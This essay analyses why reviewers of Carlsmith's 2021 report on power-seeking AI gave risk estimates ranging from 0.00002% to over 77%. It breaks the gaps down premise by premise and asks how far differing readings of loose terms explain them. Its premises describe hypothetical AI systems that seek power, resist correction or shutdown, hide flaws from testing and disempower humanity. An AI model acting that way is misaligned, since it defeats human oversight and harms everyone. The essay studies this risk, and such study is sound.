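# How much did differing interpretations drive the spread in reviewers' estimates of power-seeking AI risk?

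## What were the reviewers asked to estimate?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will destroy humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. In one version of the worry, which concerns power, people build machines that can plan, some of the machines pursue goals their designers never intended, and people permanently lose control of them. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on this danger, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He split the argument into six premises, gave each one a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to Earth-originating civilisation.

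Open Philanthropy then asked outside readers to give their own probabilities for the same premises. Twelve of their reviews are public, with overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewers may have disagreed about what will happen. They may also have taken the same words to describe different events, in which case some of their estimates don't conflict. We can't tell which without knowing what the reviewers were given.

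### The argument

Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*. He wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the argument so that people could debate it productively, and that the specific number was secondary. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims came true.

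The argument starts from the observation that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, whether it takes the form of money, computing resources, influence or protection from being switched off. So an AI system that plans well and understands its situation will tend to have a reason to seek power, even if nobody gave it power as a goal. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. It need not lead to harm if the system has the goals its designers intended, but a system with other goals has a reason to resist correction. That makes it a different sort of hazard from most technology, such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Carlsmith fears that enough systems of this kind, or capable enough ones, would leave humans permanently without control. His argument does not require a sudden leap in AI capability or a single machine that takes over the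 world by itself.

### Four terms

The premises lean on some vocabulary that Carlsmith made up for the purpose.

An APS system (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware) is an AI that meets three conditions. It beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. A group of programs that together handled a company's long-term strategy better than any human chief executive would qualify, even if no single program in the group did. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but doesn't qualify because it models only the game.

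Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, Carlsmith counts that as a failure of competence, not misalignment. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour that involves gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it isn't power-seeking in the relevant sense. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to serve town A better, or fought off engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

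A system is practically PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it actually receives. If the grid system would fight off the engineers only in a kind of storm that never arrives, it is still practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith calls a system "fully PS-aligned" if it would avoid misaligned power-seeking on every physically possible input, and he expected that standard to be very hard to reach. The premises use the weaker standard, so whether a system meets it depends partly on where people deploy the system and how closely they watch it.

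### The six premises

The table gives the substance of the questionnaire that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021) reproduces the questionnaire in full, along with one reviewer's answers. The last column shows the running product of Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Claim, in each case by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
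| Timelines | It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which their misaligned power-seeking does great damage: say, over $1 trillion between them, in 2021 dollars. | 65% | 13.5% |
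| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so reviewers had to suppose that those had all come true and then estimate how likely the next one was. The overall probability is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2), and so on up to P(6 | 1 to 5), where the bar means "given". Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures therefore applies only if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make than unsafe ones that are still tempting to use. Allowing for the chance that those conditions don't hold, he put the probability of AI causing a trillion dollars of damage by this route at about 13.5%.

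With this structure, the wording of an early premise can also affect the later estimates. A reviewer who sets a high bar for "strong incentives" will give Incentives a low figure and must then answer the next four questions assuming intense pressure to build, while a reviewer with a lower bar will assume milder pressure.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure, some in much more detail than others. The Timelines figure was his own forecast, informed by earlier Open Philanthropy research, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He based the Incentives figure mostly on how useful planning and strategic awareness are for the tasks people want done, and left 20% for the chance that collections of specialised tools would do those tasks just as well. He found Alignment Difficulty the hardest to estimate. He was unsure how hard it would be to build a system that behaves well in the conditions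 it actually meets, and how often a system that would behave badly could still look good enough to deploy. Ordinary testing should catch many problems unless the system hides them.

On High-Impact Failures, he expected the less responsible developers to take risks and the others to feel pressure to follow. But he also expected early warnings, and every developer has good reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He noted that a trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering everyone, so he gave Disempowerment only 40%. He admitted he had not thought much about Catastrophe.

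He did not treat the 5% as firm. It covers only futures in which all six premises hold, and he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters in which one of them fails. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. Even at the time of writing, he reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He wrote the definitions and presumably read them the same way each time, so two reviewers' estimates could also differ tenfold without any difference in interpretation.

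### The review

Carlsmith (2021) published the first reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with some of his replies. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

Four of the twelve published reviewers are academic philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises formal arguments that AI would seek power. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland are forecasters with a particular interest in AI. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance and Neel Nanda on the inner workings of neural networks. Leopold Aschenbrenner came from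 economics and described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

The reviewers were not a representative sample of experts. Open Philanthropy approached a few people because it expected them to have developed views that differed from the report's, in one direction or the other, so some of the spread came from the choice of reviewers, before any of them had read the premises. It also wanted thoughtful people from other backgrounds, and sent a general invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. When a reader asked why the list had so few mainstream machine-learning researchers, the reply in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* was that learning how that group in particular would react had not been a priority.

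The instructions on the form were to read the report before answering its twenty questions. Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's copies of the form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, have the same guidance on probabilities. Seven questions called for a probability, one for each premise and one for existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". Most of the others were requests for comments. Each probability question followed a summary of the relevant part of the report and a question about whether the reviewer found it persuasive. Reviewers could explain there how they understood a premise, but they didn't have to. Carlsmith also offered to answer questions by email or on a call, so reviewers could have asked him what a phrase meant.

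Soares sent free-form comments instead of filling in the form, and later published them as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He put probabilities on a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix, and he used his own idea of which AI systems are dangerous instead of Carlsmith's definition.

The reviewers also knew Carlsmith's numbers, because the report gives them and the form listed all six again just before the question about an overall figure. Aschenbrenner adopted three of the six unchanged, writing at one point "I'll accept Joe's 40% here". A reader who tried the exercise in the comments under the published reviews admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". Such anchoring pulls answers towards Carlsmith's, so the reviewers' estimates would probably have differed more if they had worked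 from the premises alone. Lifland and Levinstein, whose reviews appeared after May 2022, may have seen a copy that already included the higher estimate.

### Numbers for loosely worded claims

Open Philanthropy warned reviewers on the form that some questions "involve assigning rough subjective probabilities to imprecisely operationalized claims". Operationalising a claim means specifying a test that would settle whether it came true, and most of the premises have no such test. Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of where each reviewer stood, because it thought even a rough number was better than a word like "plausible" or "unlikely".

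A footnote defined subjective probability in terms of bets. If you would rather bet on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on Kanye West becoming the next president, with a $10,000 prize either way, you think a West presidency is less than 10% likely. This method works well for elections because everyone will agree on who won. It works less well for Incentives, because somebody would have to decide in 2070 whether the incentives had been "strong", and two reviewers could disagree about that while agreeing on every fact about the economy. Reviewers could therefore follow the footnote's definition and still give probabilities for different claims.

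Some of the six premises are more precise than others. High-Impact Failures includes a dollar figure, though someone would still have to trace the damage to misaligned power-seeking. The terms "much harder", "superficially attractive" and "strong" in other premises have no figure attached. The wording also differs slightly between versions. In the report's introduction, Carlsmith wrote of strong incentives "to build and deploy" APS systems, but the form mentions only building them.

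Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. He said that sharper ones would make disagreement easier, and he encouraged others to write them, but he also thought that a very precise premise can leave out scenarios that should count. In a footnote, he conceded that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". He wasn't more worried because a single reader can use one interpretation through all six steps, and because the overall chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 seemed to him less ambiguous than the steps leading to it.

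The first of those reasons helps a person who is working out their own view. It helps much less with comparing twelve people's answers in a table, which is how most readers have seen these reviews. Carlsmith and Open Philanthropy deliberately accepted loose wording to get estimates they could not otherwise have had. Some of the spread between 0.00002% and 77% is disagreement about AI, but because of the loose wording, some of it may only reflect people answering different questions.

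## Where did the estimates diverge, and what would show that wording was the cause?

If loose wording caused much of the spread, the reviewers should differ most on the premises with the loosest wording. Carlsmith published everyone's figures together, so part of this is easy to check. The table lists them from the highest overall estimate to the lowest, with his own at the bottom.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall estimate |
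|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
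| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |

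Soares used the shorter version of the argument, so his first 95% is conditional only on Timelines being true. His second covers every step from deployment to catastrophe. Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe, and Anonymous 2 may have misread at least one question.

The two middle estimates are 2% and 3.5%, so the median is about 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%. Seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates between 0.4% and 12%.

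Similar overall estimates can hide large disagreements about individual premises. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both estimated the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do great damage if the first three premises held. Anonymous 1 gave 90% and 10% for the same two questions.

### Which premises produced the gap?

Reviewers multiply their figures to get an overall estimate, so a ratio is the natural way to compare two reviewers. Soares didn't give six separate figures, so Kokotajlo is the most pessimistic reviewer with a full set. His figures multiply to about 44%, though he stated 65%, partly because he thought that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer. Thorstad's multiply to about 0.00002%, so Kokotajlo's product is about 2 million times Thorstad's.

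That 2 million is the product of one factor from each premise. On Incentives, for example, the factor is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can calculate what share of the gap each factor makes up. In base 10, a factor of 10 counts as 1, a factor of 100 as 2, and a factor of 2 million as about 6.3.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio | Log of the ratio | Share of the gap |
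|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 75% | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 | 2.88 | 46% |
| High-Impact Failures | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.48 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 | 2.28 | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All six | 44% | 0.00002% | about 2 million | 6.30 | 100% |

Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment account for 82% of the gap between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates. The two men agree almost exactly on Timelines and Catastrophe. Thorstad's 75% for Timelines is higher than Carlsmith's figure, so Thorstad's very low overall estimate doesn't come from thinking that powerful AI is far away.

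The figure of 2 million is sensitive to how small probabilities are stated, though. Most people would struggle to say whether their confidence in something was 0.1% or 1%, yet that choice changes the ratio as much as a choice between 5% and 50%. If Thorstad had written 1% and 5% instead of 0.1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be about 20,000, and most of it would still come from the same two premises.

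Thorstad is so far from everyone else that he would also dominate any calculation for the whole group. Without him, eight reviewers gave a clear figure for every premise: Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland, Nanda, Tarsney and Anonymous 1. Their products run from 0.4% to 44%. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance of the logarithms splits neatly among the premises:

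share of a premise = Cov(log p, log P) / Var(log P)

Here p is a reviewer's figure for the premise, P is the product of that reviewer's six figures, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A premise gets a large share if the reviewers with high products also tended to give it a high figure. The shares add up to 100% because the six logarithms add up to log P. The last two columns repeat the calculation, first with Thorstad added to the eight reviewers, then with Garfinkel removed from the eight.

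| Premise | Eight reviewers | With Thorstad | Without Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 25% | 48% | 12% |
| Timelines | 20% | 1% | 18% |
| High-Impact Failures | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% | 15% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% | 5% |

The simple prediction that looser wording produces more disagreement fits these shares poorly. "Strong incentives" is a very loose phrase, yet Incentives has the smallest share among the eight reviewers and no more than 9% in any column. High-Impact Failures includes a dollar figure and still has 17%. Alignment Difficulty fits the prediction better, since it contains both "much harder" and "superficially attractive", but half of its share among the eight depends on Garfinkel's estimate of 15%. High-Impact Failures similarly depends on Anonymous 1's estimate of 10%, and its share falls to 11% without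 that reviewer. With so few people, these percentages are only a rough guide. Disempowerment's share is the most stable when any one of these reviewers is left out.

Adding Thorstad also makes the total variance more than six times as large, so anyone asking what caused "the spread" has to specify whether they mean the distance between Thorstad and the other reviewers or the differences among the others.

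Which reviewers diverge most also depends on whether their estimates are compared by difference or by ratio. Aschenbrenner's 0.5% is 25,000 times Thorstad's 0.00002%, but the two are only half a percentage point apart. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates are 35 points apart, but one is only about twice the other. In percentage points, Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for about three-quarters of the variance in the twelve stated estimates, and Thorstad's for less than 4%.

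If Kokotajlo and Thorstad each replaced their Alignment Difficulty figure with Carlsmith's 40%, Kokotajlo's product would fall from 44% to 23%, while Thorstad's would become 400 times larger and still be below 0.01%. Percentage points are probably the better unit for someone deciding how worried to be, since going from 44% to 23% could change a decision and the change in Thorstad's product probably wouldn't. But they are a poor unit for finding where two reviewers disagreed, because the effect of each premise in percentage points depends on all the others. A reviewer can reach 44% only by giving a fairly high figure for all six premises, so no single premise produces a high estimate.

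### How much could one phrase explain?

A phrase that appears in only one premise can explain no more of the gap between two reviewers than that premise does. If Kokotajlo and Thorstad differed on Incentives only because they read "strong" differently, agreeing on one reading would remove a factor of 4.5, and Kokotajlo's product would still be about 440,000 times Thorstad's. The phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" could explain more because it belongs to Alignment Difficulty, where the two differ by a factor of 750, but removing that entire difference would still leave a factor of about 2,600.

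Aschenbrenner calculated on his own form that using Carlsmith's Timelines figure would raise his overall estimate from 0.5% to about 1.3%. That is still only about a quarter of Carlsmith's estimate, and the remaining gap is not due to disagreement about when APS systems will arrive.

The limit is less exact for a group. If all eight reviewers had given the same figure for Incentives, the variance would have fallen by about 1%. If they had all given the same figure for Alignment Difficulty, it would have fallen by 39%. This is more than the 25% in the table because reviewers who were pessimistic about Alignment Difficulty also tended to be pessimistic about other premises, and the formula divides this overlap among the premises. If the answers to the six questions had been unrelated to one another, the variance would have been about half as big.

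A term used in several premises could produce this sort of overlap, and it is the main exception to the limit. "APS system" appears by name in the first four premises, which together account for 64% of the variance among the eight. The disempowerment premise also depends on the term, because it concerns power-seeking by the same systems. One reviewer might picture a capable office assistant, and another a network of programs running a corporation. They could then give different answers to every question without disagreeing about either system. The effects might partly cancel, because the corporate network is harder to build by 2070 but more dangerous once it exists.

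Differences in general optimism could also explain the overlap. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced Carlsmith's draft, pointed out that some people are more optimistic in general, which makes it hard to compare their absolute estimates of risk. An optimistic reviewer would give lower estimates throughout the form even if they interpreted every word as Carlsmith did.

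A high bar for "strong" should raise some of the later estimates, because they assume more intense pressure to build. The net effect on the product would therefore usually be smaller than the gap at Incentives.

This analysis applies only to differences between the written estimates. Two reviewers who both wrote 80% may have had different events in mind, and a shared definition would then make their estimates differ. David Chalmers calls such apparent agreement "verbal agreement" in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Four reviewers gave the same estimate for Incentives as Carlsmith, 80%, but neither that match nor the premise's small share of the spread proves that everyone understood it alike.

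### Telling a reading from a belief

Finding where the estimates diverge isn't enough to explain why they do. For example, Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty could come from an unusual reading of the premise, great confidence about how AI will work, or both.

Chalmers illustrates this problem with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being first to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they notice the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

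Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties' apparent disagreement arises wholly because they disagree about what some expression means, and partly verbal when it arises only partly because of that. He also stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties as well as the sentence. Different readings of "strong incentives" might explain the whole gap between one pair of reviewers and none of the gap between another pair, so looking for a single answer that covers all the reviewers would be a mistake.

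Chalmers's main test is to ban the contested word and see whether the parties still disagree about anything. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer could stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have little left to dispute without the word "planet". If the replacement wording is also ambiguous, they can ban that and try again. Chalmers offers this as a rule of thumb, and it can fail when a language has no other words for the thing in dispute.

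An exchange on Aschenbrenner's form comes close to this test. Aschenbrenner argued that stories of AI "taking over the world" tend to assume a single system that suddenly leaps ahead of all the others. Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't need a single winner, replied that humans could end up like chimpanzees, which have almost no say in what happens to them even though no individual human rules the world. He then asked, without mentioning takeover, whether people and the tools they control would remain competitive with misaligned systems in a world full of advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's comments suggest that he thought they probably would, and Carlsmith was much less sure, which is a disagreement about the world rather than about wording. But the form has no second estimate from Aschenbrenner after the reply, so we can't tell how much of his lower figure came from picturing a single winner.

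When two people define a word differently, Chalmers suggests dropping it and giving each definition its own label. Carlsmith did this in the comments under the published reviews after he and Garfinkel talked past each other about planning. "Joe-planning" meant that a system uses something like a simulation to decide what to do. "Ben-planning" meant that the system also improves its overall way of behaving through that process. Carlsmith agreed that Ben-planning brings extra dangers, but argued that Joe-planning is enough for a system to notice that power would help it and to seek that power. People can dispute that claim without arguing over the word "planning". The labels cleared up part of the confusion, but neither man gave separate probabilities for the two kinds of system.

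Separate probabilities would be the most useful evidence. Suppose Anna gives 20% for Incentives and David gives 90%. Anna has a higher bar for "strong", and she says 60% when asked to use David's. The ratio of 4.5 between their estimates then splits into a factor of 3 from their different readings (60 divided by 20) and a factor of 1.5 from their different beliefs (90 divided by 60). On a logarithmic scale, the readings explain 73% of the gap. But if David gave 45% under Anna's bar, the readings would explain only a factor of 2, so it is worth asking both people and reporting both answers.

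Open Philanthropy's form didn't ask for this, but Lifland offered something similar. He gave 30% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI and roughly 35–40% for one caused by AI in any way. The broader definition raised his estimate by between a sixth and a third. It might change someone else's estimate more, but a factor of 1.3 is small compared with the differences in the table.

Another check is to have reviewers explain the argument back to its author. Garfinkel did so in detail, partly so that Carlsmith could see whether their interpretations diverged. Carlsmith replied that the summary was "basically in line with my intended interpretation", apart from a few points that were more specific than he had in mind. Yet Garfinkel's product is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. They differ most on Alignment Difficulty and Timelines, where Garfinkel's figures are lower by factors of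 2.7 and 2.2. This is good evidence that a reviewer can understand the argument well and still be much more optimistic. It isn't conclusive, because the trouble over "planning" came up after the summary in the same review.

The written reasons are the only evidence of this kind for most reviewers. A reason can concern a meaning ("I'm counting only the catastrophic cases") or a mechanism ("rival systems will keep each other in check"). Anonymous 1, for instance, gave 10% for High-Impact Failures and expected early warnings to prevent expensive disasters, which is a claim about a mechanism. A reviewer who writes only about mechanisms probably disagrees about substance. But Chalmers notes that people often can't spell out what they mean by a word, so the reviewer could have an unusual definition and never mention it.

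### Readings that cancel out

Some differences of reading change the figures for individual premises and do nothing to the overall estimate. Take an argument with two premises:

1. A severe storm will hit the town this year.
2. If one does, the bridge will collapse.

Anna calls a storm severe if the wind reaches 80 km/h, and David only if it reaches 120. Both think there is a 50% chance that the wind reaches 80 and a 10% chance that it reaches 120. They also agree that only winds of at least 120 could bring down the bridge, and that such winds would do so half the time. Anna therefore gives a 50% chance of a severe storm and a 10% chance that a severe storm brings down the bridge, while David gives 10% and 50%. Their estimates differ fivefold on each premise, but both put the chance of collapse at 5%. This is a boundary shift, in which probability moves from one premise to the other and the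 product doesn't change.

Now suppose both use Anna's definition of a storm, but David takes "collapse" to include closing the bridge for repairs, which he thinks has a 60% chance of happening in a severe storm. His overall estimate is 50% × 60% = 30%, while Anna's is 5%. The estimates differ because David's reading changes the final event, even though Anna might agree with him about how likely repairs are.

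A stricter definition in an early premise can also leave out some of the danger. If winds between 80 and 120 added one percentage point to the chance of the bridge being destroyed, Anna's total would be 6% and David's would still be 5%, because his first premise excludes those storms. Changing the definition leaves the product unchanged only when the excluded cases wouldn't have led to the final event.

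Aschenbrenner acknowledged moving the boundary between the last two premises. He mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment under Disempowerment, and said he would have given a lower figure for Catastrophe if he had counted milder kinds. It's therefore misleading to compare his figures with Carlsmith's one premise at a time (20% against 40% for Disempowerment, 50% against 95% for Catastrophe). It's fairer to multiply each person's two figures and compare the results. Aschenbrenner's product is 10% and Carlsmith's is 38%, so they differ by a factor of nearly four wherever the boundary is drawn.

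Multiplying neighbouring figures is an easy precaution in other cases as well. Anonymous 1's 10% for High-Impact Failures is 6.5 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, but the same reviewer's 90% for Disempowerment is more than twice as high as his. Multiplied together, the two figures give 9% for Anonymous 1 and 26% for Carlsmith, a factor of about three. Anonymous 1's figures could equally come from a high bar for the damage that counts or from a belief that people will catch nearly all failures early and that the few they miss will be the unstoppable ones.

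### When arguing about a word is worthwhile

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can disagree in earnest while meaning different things by the same word, though such disputes are often dismissed as verbal. They start from the philosopher R.M. Hare's story about a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Both sides use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to very different people and actions. The two sides clearly seem to disagree, and Plunkett and Sundell think they could be disagreeing about how to use the word. If so, their disagreement doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "good", though philosophers have often concluded that it does.

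In such an exchange, called a metalinguistic negotiation, the speakers may be working out which concepts to use or how to make a vague term precise, according to Sundell and Plunkett in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*. Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. She objects to using it as a general account of disagreements about what is good or beautiful, which leaves open whether people sometimes negotiate over a definition for good reasons.

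Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that can produce a plan but don't pursue any objective, which he wanted to exclude. Both understood the proposal, but they disagreed about which systems the term should cover in an argument about danger, and a good answer to that depends on facts about AI.

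When comparing estimates, this still counts as a difference in interpretation, because the two definitions describe different events, and one person could consistently give them different probabilities. The commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition of risk from misaligned AI can lower the estimate by moving some dangers into a broader category. But a reader who saw only the lower number could feel safer than the reviewer who gave it.

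## What did reviewers take "strong incentives" to mean?

Reviewers' figures for Incentives range from 20% to 90%. The claim was that if it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070, "there will be strong incentives" to build them. Open Philanthropy explained "incentives" in a footnote to the form, but nobody told reviewers how strong the incentives had to be.

### The flammable tables

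On the footnote's definition, there are incentives to build flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can make, or the most efficient kind. This is true even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant tables. Similarly, a company can have an incentive to build AI that plans and understands its situation even if no customer cares about planning, as long as customers want something that such systems provide most cheaply.

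Carlsmith needed this broad sense because he had three reasons for expecting incentives. He gave the most weight to usefulness. Many jobs people want done, such as selling a product or running an experiment, seem to need a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses accordingly, especially in new situations with little room for trial and error.

His second reason was that, with the available techniques, building a planner may be the cheapest way to automate a job, even if the job doesn't require planning. Developers often have little training data for a particular job, so they may prefer one general system that can learn new jobs from a few examples, and the best way to build such a system might produce a planner. His third reason was that planning could be a byproduct of sophistication. A developer might train a system only to predict text and end up with one that makes plans,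 perhaps without being able to tell that it does.

Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning, and developers might avoid APS systems because they are dangerous. He thought people had a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine would need. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though people might have expected them to need it.

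The footnote rules out counting only the demand for planning itself, but it doesn't clarify what "strong" means. In the report's version of the example, people will pay "lots of money" for tables, but in the form's version they will simply buy them.

### Four readings and one market

A reviewer could reasonably take the premise in at least four ways: that somebody wants to build APS systems, that people spend large sums on them, that they beat every alternative that lacks planning or strategic awareness, or that they beat the alternatives when they first become feasible, not decades later.

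Imagine the market for software that runs factories. Engineers have just learned to build an APS system that can do the job. The rival product is a bundle of specialised tools that don't plan, even when they work together. Ruth thinks the market could go in four ways:

- There is a 35% chance that the APS system is better than the bundle from the start.
- There is a 15% chance that it overtakes the bundle ten years later, but still before 2070.
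- There is a 45% chance that the bundle stays better, but some factory owners still spend several billion dollars a year on APS systems.
- There is a 5% chance that the bundle stays better and spending on APS systems never reaches $1 billion a year, though a few enthusiasts want to build them.

Her answer to the Incentives question depends on which of these outcomes count.

| Reading of "strong incentives" | Ruth's answer |
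|---|---|
| Somebody wants to build APS systems | 100% |
| People spend at least $1 billion a year on them | 95% |
| They beat the alternatives at some point before 2070 | 50% |
| They beat the alternatives as soon as they are feasible | 35% |

Her overall estimate of risk would change less than these figures. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if APS systems beat the alternatives, 10% if they remain a multibillion-dollar niche, and zero otherwise. On the spending reading, her total is 50% × 20% + 45% × 10%, or 14.5%. If she requires APS systems to beat the alternatives, it is 50% × 20%, or 10%. Her Incentives figure falls by almost half but her total by less than a third, because on the stricter reading the later premises cover only the more dangerous cases. The 4.5-point difference is the risk from niche APS systems, which the stricter reading excludes.

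Carlsmith's own reading seems closest to the third. He assumed that people would want to automate powerful tasks, and asked whether they would use APS systems to do it. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of those tasks. But he didn't say for how many tasks APS systems had to be better, or by how much, and he didn't require them to be better from the start.

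### The reasons behind the figures

Thorstad gave 20%, Nanda and both anonymous reviewers 50%, Levinstein 65%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland 90%. The other four who answered matched Carlsmith's 80%.

Aschenbrenner put most weight on usefulness. He thought it quite plausible that explosive economic growth from AI would require APS systems, because simpler systems that answer questions would probably still need people working alongside them. If so, he expected "extremely large incentives". This combines two of the readings, since the economic gains would be enormous and only APS systems could produce them.

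He also expected APS systems to arrive later than other extremely capable AI, which would give the alternatives a head start. If he had required APS systems to beat the alternatives as soon as they were feasible, that expectation should have lowered his estimate. His estimate was still 80%, so he probably wasn't using the strictest reading.

Elsewhere on the form, Aschenbrenner argued that narrow AI, such as programs for cyber defence, would help people keep APS systems in check. Carlsmith replied that planning and strategic awareness might well give APS systems an advantage, and that if they didn't, that would affect the Incentives estimate too. Aschenbrenner's two answers are consistent if APS systems are uniquely good at producing growth but not uniquely good at winning conflicts. But a reviewer who thinks narrow tools are just as good at everything should lower their estimates for both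 Incentives and Disempowerment.

Garfinkel reached 80% for different reasons. He found "available techniques" the most convincing reason and didn't think that systems that plan are inherently more useful. He argued that a system can in principle learn any useful behaviour from enough experience, so a version of AlphaGo that never planned could eventually match the real one. But it is often impractical to give a system that much real-world experience, and planning reaches the same standard far more efficiently. He doubted that planning would emerge as a byproduct in some kinds of neural network, however sophisticated they became.

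Carlsmith answered with the example of a machine that lands on an unfamiliar planet and has to build a working car from local materials by a deadline. He couldn't see how it would succeed without predicting the results of its actions. They disagreed partly because they had different concepts of planning, but they also had different reasons for the same 80% estimate. If someone invented a cheap way to train systems that don't plan, Garfinkel would have good reason to lower his estimate, while Carlsmith could still say that some jobs require planning.

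The footnote probably helped keep the two men's estimates close. If "incentives" had meant only a demand for planning itself, Garfinkel's doubts about usefulness would have given him a reason to answer well below 80%.

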